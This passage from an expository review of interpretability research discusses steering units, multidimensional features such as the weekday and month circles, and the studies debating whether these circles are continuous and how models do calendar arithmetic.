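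*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a different unit, the average distance between two languages along the steering direction. Pushes that are the same fraction of activation length can differ in this unit. Suppose activations have length 100 in two models, and French and English texts are 4 apart in one and 20 apart in the other. A push of length 4 is 4% of the activation length in both models, but it covers the whole distance between the languages in the first and only a fifth of it in the second. *REACT* (2026) adds that models also differ in how sensitively their later layers respond to an edit, so no measure based on length alone guarantees equal effects.

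### When steerability seemed to grow with scale

Wu, Zhao and Chen show how units can distort a comparison between models. They audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first added the raw mean difference for a concept such as "Paris" in several Qwen3 models, using the same coefficient and relative depth in each. The effect on the probability of the concept's first token rose steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which made it look as if steerability emerged with scale.

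But the same coefficient gave a different relative strength in each model, with the added vector's length ranging from 12% to 27% of the activation's length and no clear relation to model size. Wu, Zhao and Chen then measured strength as a fraction of the activation's length, and chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts before testing them on others. They also changed the measure of success to how much steering favoured the target concept over a matched control, such as Paris over Tokyo. With these changes, steering worked at every model size and the trend was no longer statistically significant.

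They attribute the original trend to the combination of raw units, the first-token measure and a fixed layer and strength, and argue that correcting any one of these removes it. Their case that the combination was responsible is the more convincing part, since the dose didn't rise steadily with model size and units alone couldn't easily have produced a steady rise in the effect. Their case that any single correction removes the trend is weaker. The corrected estimate was still an increase of 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), and some intervals were far wider when they varied the units and the choice of layer and strength separately. A moderate increase with scale therefore remains possible, and the audit mainly shows that the original method couldn't have established one.

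### Neurons that prefer a number

The audit also found that the choice of statistic can determine what kind of scale a researcher sees. Wu, Zhao and Chen recorded neurons while models read "The number is n" for each n from 1 to 40. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with n, the activations of the top neurons all consistently rose or fell with the number. But a neuron with activations of 0, 1 and 0 for the numbers 10, 20 and 30 would have zero linear correlation with the number, even though it would be an excellent detector of 20.

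When they instead used a curved (quadratic) fit, they found such bell-shaped neurons in every model. Among the 30 best-tuned neurons, these were common in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families but rare or absent in Qwen. To check that the neurons weren't just responding to particular digits, they compared responses to "17" and "seventeen". In Llama, Phi and Mistral, the two response curves correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 on average, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons, so the neurons seem to be tuned partly to the number itself.

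A neuron with a bell-shaped response to numbers activates more strongly the closer a number is to the one at which it peaks, so a larger activation doesn't mean a larger number. A group of these neurons can still look like a single numeric direction. If three neurons respond only to 10, 20 and 30 respectively, a probe with the weights (10, 20, 30) outputs all three numbers correctly, just as a probe could compute latitude from features for individual countries. But doubling the activation for 20, from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 2, 0), makes the probe output 40, although only the neuron for 20 is active.

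## When does a feature need more than one dimension?

The wind in an earlier example took two numbers, one for its eastward part and one for its northward part. We could call this one two-dimensional feature or two ordinary features, each with its own direction. Any two directions span a plane, so finding that a concept occupies a plane doesn't settle which description is better. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a statistical test to distinguish the two cases, based on how the activations are distributed within the plane.

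### Two ways to reduce a feature

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns one or more coordinates to some inputs and is inactive on all others. They call it reducible if we can rotate and shift the axes so that the coordinates fall into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
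- Mixture: the distribution has two parts that don't overlap, and b is always zero in one of them. In symbols, p(a, b) = w q(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) r(a, b), where w is the share of inputs in the first part and δ(b) holds b at zero.

A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes meets either condition.

Latitude and longitude are their example of a separable feature. The two always occur together, but if knowing a place's latitude doesn't help us predict its longitude, we can treat them as separate features without losing information. For real places, the two are only roughly independent. A city at 45° south, for instance, is almost certainly in South America or New Zealand.

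Their example of a mixture is a "one-hot" code for dog breeds, in which each breed has its own coordinate. A beagle might be (1, 0, 0), a poodle (0, 1, 0) and a husky (0, 0, 1). Only one coordinate is nonzero at a time, so the code reduces to three separate one-dimensional features.

A circle meets neither condition. Suppose the angle θ is equally likely to take any value, and let x = cos θ and y = sin θ. Both coordinates average zero, and so does their product, because cos θ sin θ = ½ sin 2θ. The coordinates are uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because x² + y² = 1. For example, y must be 0 when x is 1, and 1 or −1 when x is 0. Rotating the axes gives the same circle, so no rotation makes the coordinates independent. The circle isn't a mixture, since a straight line crosses it at no more than two points.

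Some circular arrangements can be reduced to one-dimensional features. Suppose a network places four equally common seasons at quarter turns, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). Rotating them by 45 degrees puts them at the corners of a square, (±0.71, ±0.71). The first coordinate is now positive in autumn and winter, when days are shorter than nights, and the second is positive in winter and spring, when days are getting longer. These coordinates are independent, so the circle consists of two yes-or-no features. The seven days of the week or the twelve months can't be split this way if they lie on a circle. Independent coordinates would arrange the points in a grid, and a circle meets each row or column at most twice, so the grid could have at most four points.

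### Measuring degrees of reducibility

Real activations are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the conditions with two indices. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b across all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when they are independent. For the four seasons, the mutual information is 1 bit on the original axes and 0 after the rotation, so the index is 0.

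The mixture index measures how much of the distribution fits into a thin, flat band. It is the largest value, over all vectors v and constants c, of the probability that

|v · f + c| < ε √(average of (v · f + c)²),

where f is the feature's list of coordinates. With ε = 0.1, the value that Engels and colleagues used, the index for three equally common dog breeds is 67%, because two of the three have a beagle coordinate of zero. Points spread evenly around a circle give about 22%, with the best band lying along the rim.

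More basically, we also need the index because the mixture condition, read literally, applies to any finite set of points, since we can always draw a line through two of them. If every mention of a weekday landed on one of seven exact points, two-sevenths of the distribution would lie on one line. An index of 29% suggests that the weekdays are much less of a mixture than the three breeds, but it doesn't give us a cutoff for what counts as a mixture.

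How reducible a feature is also depends on the texts. If 40% of the texts are about winter and 20% are about each other season, the two yes-or-no features are no longer independent. Each is positive in 60% of the texts, so if they were independent, both would be positive in 36%. Instead, both are positive in the 40% that are about winter. The feature would then be slightly less reducible, even though the network is the same.

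### Superposition with subspaces

Engels and colleagues used these definitions to revise the superposition hypothesis. In the formula of Elhage and colleagues, each feature multiplies a direction by a single number. In the revised version,

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₙfₙ,

where each fᵢ is an irreducible feature with one or more coordinates, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the small subspace that holds it. Each feature is zero on most inputs. Different subspaces are almost orthogonal, meaning that no unit vector in one has a dot product larger than some small δ with a unit vector in another. When every feature has one coordinate, this is the original formula.

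An activation space can still hold exponentially many features. Engels and colleagues prove that a d-dimensional space can hold at least on the order of e^(Cδ²d/m²)/m subspaces of this kind, where m is the largest number of dimensions in any subspace and C is a constant. Raising m from one to two divides the exponent by four. Their upper bound is far higher, so the true maximum is unknown. If it is close to the lower bound, training would strongly favor giving each feature as few dimensions as possible.

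### Searching a dictionary for circles

A sparse autoencoder can help reveal planes even though it assigns a single direction to each dictionary entry, because its errors follow a pattern. Two entries are enough to span a circle's plane, but most points on the circle then require both at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With more entries available, the autoencoder spreads many directions around the circle and uses only a few for each point.

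Engels and colleagues therefore grouped dictionary directions that had high cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activations from each group's directions alone, then examined the result along its main axes of variation (its principal components). In a synthetic test with two circles in orthogonal planes, the method recovered both almost perfectly.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" divided about 25,000 dictionary entries from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half of the clusters by eye. Three showed clear circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, which changed the circle's radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. The paper also inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters from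 layer 8 of Mistral 7B and found days and months again, but no other obvious examples.

They also computed both indices for all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, averaging over several two-dimensional views of each, and ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The researchers had already picked out these circles by eye, so the indices agree reasonably well with human judgment, but most of the clusters ranked near them had no clear interpretation. The ranking also depends on how the indices are combined. With another formula, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th.

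### Do models calculate with the circles?

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They wrote 49 prompts about days, combining seven starting days with seven durations, and 144 about months, combining twelve starting months with twelve durations.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
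| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do this arithmetic. In Lee and colleagues' terms, the circles are evidence that the representation forms, but not that the model uses it for this task.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues edited the activation at the word for the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from its five main components to a point on a circle, such as (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) for day k. Then they moved that point to the position of a different day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. If the model used the circle, it should now answer as though the question had named the new day. They measured success by subtracting the new answer's score (before conversion into probabilities) from the score of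 the originally correct answer, so a negative result means the model gave the new answer the higher score.

In the early layers, this edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the new day. The edit replaced everything else in the activation with an average, so two coordinates were nearly enough to specify the day. It also usually worked better than copying the five main components from the other prompt. However, that comparison is biased towards the circle, because copying left the rest of the activation in place, including any other traces of the original day.

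The plane found by clustering worked too. At layer 8 of Mistral, it gave a score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the plane fitted to the task. When the researchers applied both layer 8 planes at layer 6, the clustering plane gave −2.32 and the task-fitted plane gave 0.03. The clustering plane was far more stable between these two layers, although it came from an autoencoder dictionary learned from general text without any labels.

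Engels and colleagues also moved the point off the circle, to different angles and to distances from the center between zero and twice the radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This suggests the model uses both dimensions of the plane together, because no single direction in it determines the answer.

### A ray for every weekday

Olah wrote the Anthropic update that separated addition and scaling from one-dimensionality in response to an early version of this work. By his definition, a circle can still be linear. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), then doubling Tuesday's vector gives about (1.25, 1.56), which is a more intense Tuesday. The day therefore depends only on the vector's angle, while its length represents intensity.

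As with the wind, a probe or steering vector for a single value can therefore work normally. But Olah points out that no ray is privileged, so if each one counted as a feature, a plane would contain infinitely many. He suspects that any multidimensional feature could also be described by a few one-dimensional features that span the same space. Which description is more natural depends partly on whether the points between the named values mean anything, a question that *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) has reopened for weekdays.

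A circular code also can't represent two weekdays at once by adding their vectors. Sunday's vector plus Tuesday's is (1.25, 0), which lies on Monday's ray. If the seven days had orthogonal directions instead, the sum would represent Sunday and Tuesday together. Addition can still combine a weekday on the circle with a different feature, such as French.

Engels and colleagues accept Olah's distinction. They now describe their circles as linear because each lies in a small linear subspace, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. Their evidence counts against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but it is consistent with the sum formula.

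### Categories as polytopes

Unordered categories can also need several dimensions. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend their earlier work on word pairs to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. They require that adding the animal vector makes animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat". If the origin is chosen suitably, every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word must have a dot product of zero.

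That shared value gives the vector a length as well as a direction. Park and colleagues can then represent each category of a concept, such as mammal, bird, reptile or fish, by a vector, and the whole concept by the polytope (a flat-sided shape, such as a polygon or a pyramid) with those vectors as its corners. Moving from one corner to another changes the category while leaving "animal" unchanged. If the animal vector is (2, 0), the mammal and bird vectors might be (2, 1.5) and (2, −1.5). The animal vector has a dot product of 4 with both, so adding it favours neither. The difference between the mammal and bird vectors, (0, 3), is orthogonal to the animal vector.

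According to *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a poster on the same work, the k categories of a concept form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions if, for any set of probabilities over them, there is a context that produces it. (A simplex is a triangle for three categories and a triangular pyramid for four.) One dimension isn't enough for three words, for example. If they are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, a final activation of value h gives them scores of 0, h and 2h, so the middle word can never be the most likely. Placing the words at the corners of a triangle lets each one be the most likely for some activation.

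Seven weekdays on a circle can also each score highest, but the two highest-scoring days are always neighbours. A final layer that used only this plane could never make Monday and Thursday the two most likely answers. It would need more dimensions to express that kind of uncertainty, up to six to set the seven days' probabilities freely. A concept can therefore need more dimensions to express uncertainty between values than to identify a single value.

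Park and colleagues tested the theory on the final layer of Gemma 2B, using 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They estimated each group's vector from 70% of its words. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the group and 0 for other words. The remaining members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the members' average also fell to about 0.

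Categories of random words look orthogonal under the causal inner product, and the critique *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* found that they also form simplices. This is unsurprising, because almost any four points in a space with thousands of dimensions form a triangular pyramid, which is a simplex. A simplex alone is therefore not evidence that the categories are meaningful.

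Park replied that the main contribution was the definition of vectors with a length, from which the polytopes follow. The theory also predicts that each category's words cluster at its corner, though Park acknowledged that in practice they are somewhat spread out. This is the informative prediction, and the results for held-out words support it, since shuffled words failed the same test. But *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that networks trained to classify are known to push categories towards the corners of a simplex in their final layer, and that later work extends this to next-word prediction. The shape may therefore reflect that training objective more than how earlier layers organise meaning.

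Under Engels and colleagues' definition, a simplex of categories is reducible for the same reason as the dog-breed case. Park and colleagues count it as one concept because its values are mutually exclusive. The two groups agree on where the points are but use different criteria for grouping dimensions together.

### Where the statistical tests fall short

The tests depend only on how often values occur together, not on how the network uses them. Latitude and longitude might be independent, but a network that names the compass direction from one city to another has to combine them. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on interventions instead, which would test whether a subspace can be split without changing the model's answers on a task. They decided against it because it requires choosing a set of prompts in advance, which would rule out an open-ended search.

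In practice, they applied the indices only to two-dimensional views. A sphere would look like a filled disc from any angle, and a feature with ten dimensions might not look unusual in any single view. They give this as one possible reason they found so few interpretable examples. Others are that the clustering was too weak, that they failed to understand some high-scoring clusters, or that few such features exist. The search therefore shows that some features fit a circle better than a line, but not how common such features are.

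### Dictionaries of subspaces

Several newer methods look for subspaces directly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) first quantifies how poorly ordinary dictionaries represent them. If a feature fills a small region of a D-dimensional subspace and a dictionary can use only k < D entries at a time, the dictionary needs at least a constant times (t/ε)^((D−k)/k) entries to keep the error below ε for activations of length t.

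When a single entry reconstructs each point on a circle, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of entries. If the error may be at most 10% of the radius, each direction covers about 5.7 degrees on either side of its line, so the circle needs 16 directions, or 32 if coefficients can't be negative. With two entries at a time, two directions reconstruct the circle perfectly. A large family of dictionary entries for months could therefore come from a single plane, so it isn't evidence that the model has that many separate features.

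Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionary selects groups of directions instead of single ones. In Mistral 7B, one group contained the complete ring of months in calendar order, while an ordinary autoencoder spread the months over many entries. In GPT-2, their dictionary predicted the members of concept families more accurately from a few coordinates, but it reconstructed activations less accurately.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and a local subspace. The axes inside a region can be rotated without changing the fit, so only the subspace as a whole has a definite meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, steering towards a region's centre worked better than steering with dictionary features in most settings, but a centre is a single point, so that result doesn't test the subspaces.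 The results also don't show how many dimensions a concept needs, because Shafran and colleagues gave every region ten dimensions as a practical compromise.

A third approach divides the whole space into orthogonal subspaces that share as little information as possible. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) rotate the axes until each activation lies close to its nearest neighbour within every subspace, and merge subspaces that still share too much information. At one layer of GPT-2, separate subspaces held the current word, the previous word, the position and the topic.

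To test whether the model uses these subspaces, Huang and Hahn took five pieces of information from known GPT-2 circuits and swapped one subspace at a time between prompts. They scored how concentrated the effect was, from 0 if it was spread evenly across subspaces to nearly 1 if it came from a single subspace. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of dictionary features found with an adapted version of Engels and colleagues' method, and 0.21 for random subspaces. But their search began with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so it couldn't have isolated a two-dimensional circle.

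Huang and Hahn suggest that each of their subspaces holds one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues, because its values depend on each other. Yet they describe those values as mutually exclusive, like "Alice" and "Bob" as the subject of a sentence, and such values form a mixture if their directions are orthogonal. Superposition inside the subspace makes the feature look much less like a mixture. If 20 mutually exclusive values have orthogonal directions, 19 of them have a coordinate of zero on any one value's axis. If they share five dimensions instead, a four-dimensional slice through the origin generally contains only four of the 20 directions.

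The most direct estimate of dimension comes from image models. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries that choose a few blocks of directions for each input and allow any combination of values within a chosen block. On synthetic sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, the blocks explained 93–97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary dictionary. A large advantage is unsurprising there, because the synthetic data matched the block method's assumptions. In DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, the blocks also gave a shorter description of real activations than single directions did, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions.

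## Is the circle of weekdays one continuous variable?

The seven days sit at seven points on a rough circle, but a circle also has points between them. If position on it stood for time, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday would mean midnight. It could also mean nothing at all. Three descriptions fit the same picture, and they predict different things:

- Seven directions in a plane: activations gather along seven rays, and a point between two rays has no meaning of its own.
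- A two-dimensional feature: the model reads both coordinates of the plane together, so moving a point within the plane changes the day. Nothing need lie between the days.
- A continuous manifold: some inputs put the activation between two days, and the model treats such points as intermediate values.

The edits that moved a starting day around the circle in Mistral and Llama support the second description, but they don't distinguish between the first and the third.

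### The case for a continuous ring

In the plots made by Engels and colleagues, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours. To test whether points could fall between them, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto a plane fitted to the plain day names. The early version of each day moved towards the previous day and the late version towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They took this as evidence that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, but they only plotted the positions and didn't test whether the model uses the shifts.

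Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, added evidence from steering. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They drew a smooth closed curve (a cubic spline) through the seven averages and a second curve through the model's average outputs, treating each output as eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The outputs also formed a ring, because the model gives most of its leftover probability to the days next to its answer. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they measured straight-line distances between activations.

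For each pair of days, they moved the activation from one day's average to the other's in 50 steps. Probability passed through the intermediate days in order when they followed the curve. A straight path made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, and the outputs strayed about 2.7 times as far from the output curve.

The geometry of a circle explains much of the jump. Tuesday and Friday are 154 degrees apart on a perfect circle, so the straight line between them comes within 0.22 of a radius of the centre. The line crosses the rays from the centre to Wednesday and Thursday within the middle 11% of its length, where the vector is short. A researcher who steers in equal steps along the line will therefore see almost nothing of those two days.

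The orderly path along the curve is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks. The curve was constructed to pass through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, so following it from Tuesday to Friday necessarily passes through both. The interpretability company Goodfire, in its own account of the work, describes the outputs as seven clusters with a path fitted through them. Staying close to that path therefore doesn't show that the model produces outputs between the clusters without intervention.

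### Seven minima

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested the space between the days directly. They put each day into 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", averaged the activations at the weekday token, and fitted the same kind of closed curve. Let σ(u) be the point on the curve at position u, which runs from 0 to 1 over the week, and let c be the average for the day in the sentence. To steer, they replaced the activation a with

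a + σ(u) − c.

When u lands on another day, the intervention adds the mean difference between the two days. Other values of u put the activation on an arc between two days. The main test used ordinary sentences rather than arithmetic questions because the questions require the model to name a day, which could itself create discrete steps. Weekday names received 74% of the next-token probability after the arithmetic questions and 2% after the ordinary sentences.

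They first moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between. The same procedure at layer 28 gave a smoother response. The unevenness also grew from layer to layer, so it didn't arise only at the final output.

Next they measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of the layer 28 activation changes when each coordinate at layer 2 changes slightly. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines the sensitivity in all directions into one number. On a grid of points inside and outside the ring, the norm had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended outwards beyond the ring.

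Low sensitivity matters here because of earlier work on how networks respond to small edits. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions of activation space, separated by sharp boundaries, where small changes hardly affect the output. *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes the same pattern between one input and another, where the output changes little for most of the way and then switches suddenly. Gupta and colleagues treat low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is of a kind the model normally produces, though they say the reliability of this sign needs more study.

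The strength of the pattern depends on the direction of the small change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the space of the day averages | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
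| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast along the ring is large in Llama and Mistral, but it is modest in other directions and absent in GPT-2 XL. Weekday names in the output account for part of the effect. When Gupta and colleagues removed all 14 weekday tokens from Llama's output before computing its probabilities, the seven peaks shrank but remained.

Even a strong staircase is compatible with a continuous variable. If layer 2 stored a continuous angle and later layers rounded it to the nearest day, the output would still change in steps. The staircase reflects how the rest of the network reads the ring. To find out whether the ring holds intermediate values, we need inputs that should produce them.

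### What could lie between two days?

Time of day is the obvious candidate. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}" and read the activation at the weekday token. The direction of greatest variation tracked the time almost perfectly, and the next two directions formed the weekday plane. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation among the average activations for different hours lay outside that plane.

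The small part that remained did behave as Engels and colleagues had reported, with early times shifted towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But if the ring ran continuously through the week, each day would cover a seventh of the circle, or 51 degrees, and the times just before and after midnight would lie almost 26 degrees from the day's average. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

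They also tested whether the model uses position on the ring to represent the time of day. They took sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and steered the weekday token towards a neighbouring day. If position on the ring represented time, moving 30% of the way to the next day should add about seven hours. Moving up to halfway changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also steered by the same distance along the difference between late and early activations, after removing the part along the ring. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore has a usable direction for time of day that is separate from the weekday ring.

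Points between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. Individual activations stayed near the ray of one of the two named days. If the model represented an even split by averaging the two days' vectors, "Monday or Wednesday" would point towards Tuesday. The activations moved inwards along the ray as the split became more even. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest ray hardly changed.

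Averaging the activations over all the sentences would have hidden this, because the mean of a Monday cluster and a Wednesday cluster falls between them even if no single activation does. The pattern fits Olah's idea that a vector's direction gives the value and its length gives the intensity, so that less certainty makes the vector shorter. The pattern is least clear for adjacent days, where the two clusters overlap and a continuous ring would be most plausible. The measurements come from the full stop at the end of the sentence, where the model has processed both options, but in natural text the ring is sharpest at the weekday token.

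Some other concept may fill the gaps, so Gupta and colleagues searched more broadly. They took 49,678 short excerpts, each ending in a weekday, from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They used about a third of them to find the weekday plane and projected the activations from the rest onto it. The gaps looked full at first, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart.

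They then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven activations with the same preceding text, and subtracted the mean of the seven from each. This removes any shift that the text gives to all the days alike, but not a rotation around the ring, which would move days on opposite sides in roughly opposite directions. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, leaving seven separate clusters, so context mostly moves the whole ring without turning it. Because the centre of the ring depends on the text, the position of a single activation in the plane is a poor guide to whether it lies "between" two days.

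### Reconciling the results

Gupta and colleagues reproduced both earlier findings but interpret them differently. On the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, steering the starting day at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering at the answer position at layer 28 produced smooth changes. They attribute the difference to the number of layers that remain after the edit. Near the output, a blend of two days turns almost directly into a blend of two probabilities. After an early edit, many layers can suppress small differences and amplify large ones. Smooth steering at layer 28 is therefore compatible with seven discrete states in earlier layers. The layer 2 edit also changes the day in the question, whereas the layer 28 edit changes the answer.

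"Very early" and "very late" cause real but small shifts, similar to those from irrelevant phrases, and the shifts have no measurable effect on the hour Llama predicts. This is good evidence against reading them as clock time in Llama. The causal test covered only Llama, while Engels and colleagues had studied Mistral.

The study covers only weekdays, which are discrete in ordinary language. English has no name for a point between two days, so weekdays may be an especially unfavourable case for continuity. Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a better test. Their results also depend on how they drew the curve, and another curve through the same seven averages might pass through less sensitive regions. They reply that this possibility is itself a reason for caution, because researchers who steer along fitted curves draw them the same way.

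### Where does the circle come from?

Patterns in the training text can explain why a circle forms, whether or not it is continuous. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues counted which words appear together in passages from Wikipedia. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and the other months follow the same pattern. When they applied principal component analysis to lists of the months in each passage, without using a neural network, the months formed a circle.

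They then trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of 10,000 words into 1,000 numbers. Its vectors for the months also formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they appear with. This overlap helps the network, because "December" is evidence for "Christmas". When the autoencoder had more room, the months moved towards separate orthogonal directions and the circle disappeared. Here the circle saves space by exploiting correlations. It differs from the value-coding circles in networks trained on modular addition, where the numbers in the training data have no such correlations.

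Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the shape is a circle and not some other arrangement. Simple word embeddings approximately encode a matrix M whose entry for words i and j is

log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the words appear near each other and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. Their key assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They found that this describes real text well.

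We can work out the consequence for seven days with invented numbers. Let the entry be 3 for a day with itself, 2 for neighbours, 1 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. Take the list of values cos(2πj/7), where j numbers the days, and multiply it by M. The result is the same list multiplied by

3 + 4 cos(51.4°) + 2 cos(102.9°) = 5.05,

so the list is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 5.05. The matching list of sines has the same eigenvalue. Waves that go round two or three times in a week have eigenvalues of only 0.31 and 0.64. The embedding uses these waves as coordinates, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The two strongest, apart from a constant shared by all the days, therefore place day j at (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), which is a point on a circle. In this example, that plane contains 84% of the variation among the seven vectors.

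Karkada and colleagues erased every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, leaving out "May" because it has other meanings, and the months still lay in the right order around a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, so the months get their positions from how often they co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary. A handful of strongly seasonal words restored the order, but number words did not. The correlations between months that Prieto and colleagues measured are therefore sufficient for a circle but not necessary.

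The proofs apply to word embeddings, although the predicted shapes also match those in large language models. Both studies measured months, so extending the result to weekdays is an inference. If it holds, it fits the seven-direction description, because the calculation above uses only the statistics of seven words and requires no inputs between them. The same may not be true of months, because time of year is a continuous variable that affects many words, and some of those words might fall between two months.

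### Does the model calculate by going round the circle?

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition rather than by turning halfway around the circle of months. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

They located the calculation by training small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts to change the starting month, the number of months or the answer. They could change the two inputs separately just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer just after it. The answer had no recognisable circle at that point, and their probes found one reliably only from layers 22–25.

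The most telling experiment moved the contents of the answer subspace from a question about months into a plain addition prompt. When the question was "six months after August", the addition prompt tended to produce 14. It sometimes produced 114, which counted as a match because the sums in these questions never need a hundreds digit. The predicted sum came out in over 60% of cases. Questions with the sums 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers. A circle of twelve months can't represent that difference, because 3 and 15 are the same point on it. The reverse swap also worked, and moving the contents from 6 + 8 into a question about months changed its answer to February.

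The model's mistakes also look more like addition than rotation. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68% when the sum was between 13 and 24. Rotation would treat four months after January and four months after November alike. The model gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October". In 63% of swaps from wrongly answered prompts of this kind, the addition prompt still produced the correct sum.

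The calculation does use circles, but with the periods of decimal numbers. The sum 14 corresponds to an angle of 144 degrees on a circle of period 10, 288 degrees on one of period 5 and 0 degrees on one of period 2. Feucht and colleagues found probes for such circles using addition prompts alone, then used them to steer answers about months, days and hours. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold, and steering still failed on some prompts, so other parts of the activation must matter too. Most of layer 18's contribution to the calculation comes from just 28 neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%.

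The results for weekdays are the least clear. Swaps from weekday questions into addition gave numbers four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the same neurons take part, but say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The model also has less difficulty wrapping around with weekdays, where accuracy falls from 95% to 88% when the sum passes 7 but not 14. The evidence for decimal addition is therefore stronger for months than for weekdays, which started the dispute.

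None of this contradicts the patching results of Engels and colleagues. Those results show that later layers read the starting day from the plane, but not that they add by rotating within it. A model that converts the angle for Friday into a number before adding would respond to the edit in the same way as one that rotates. The two studies also used different models, which could calculate differently.

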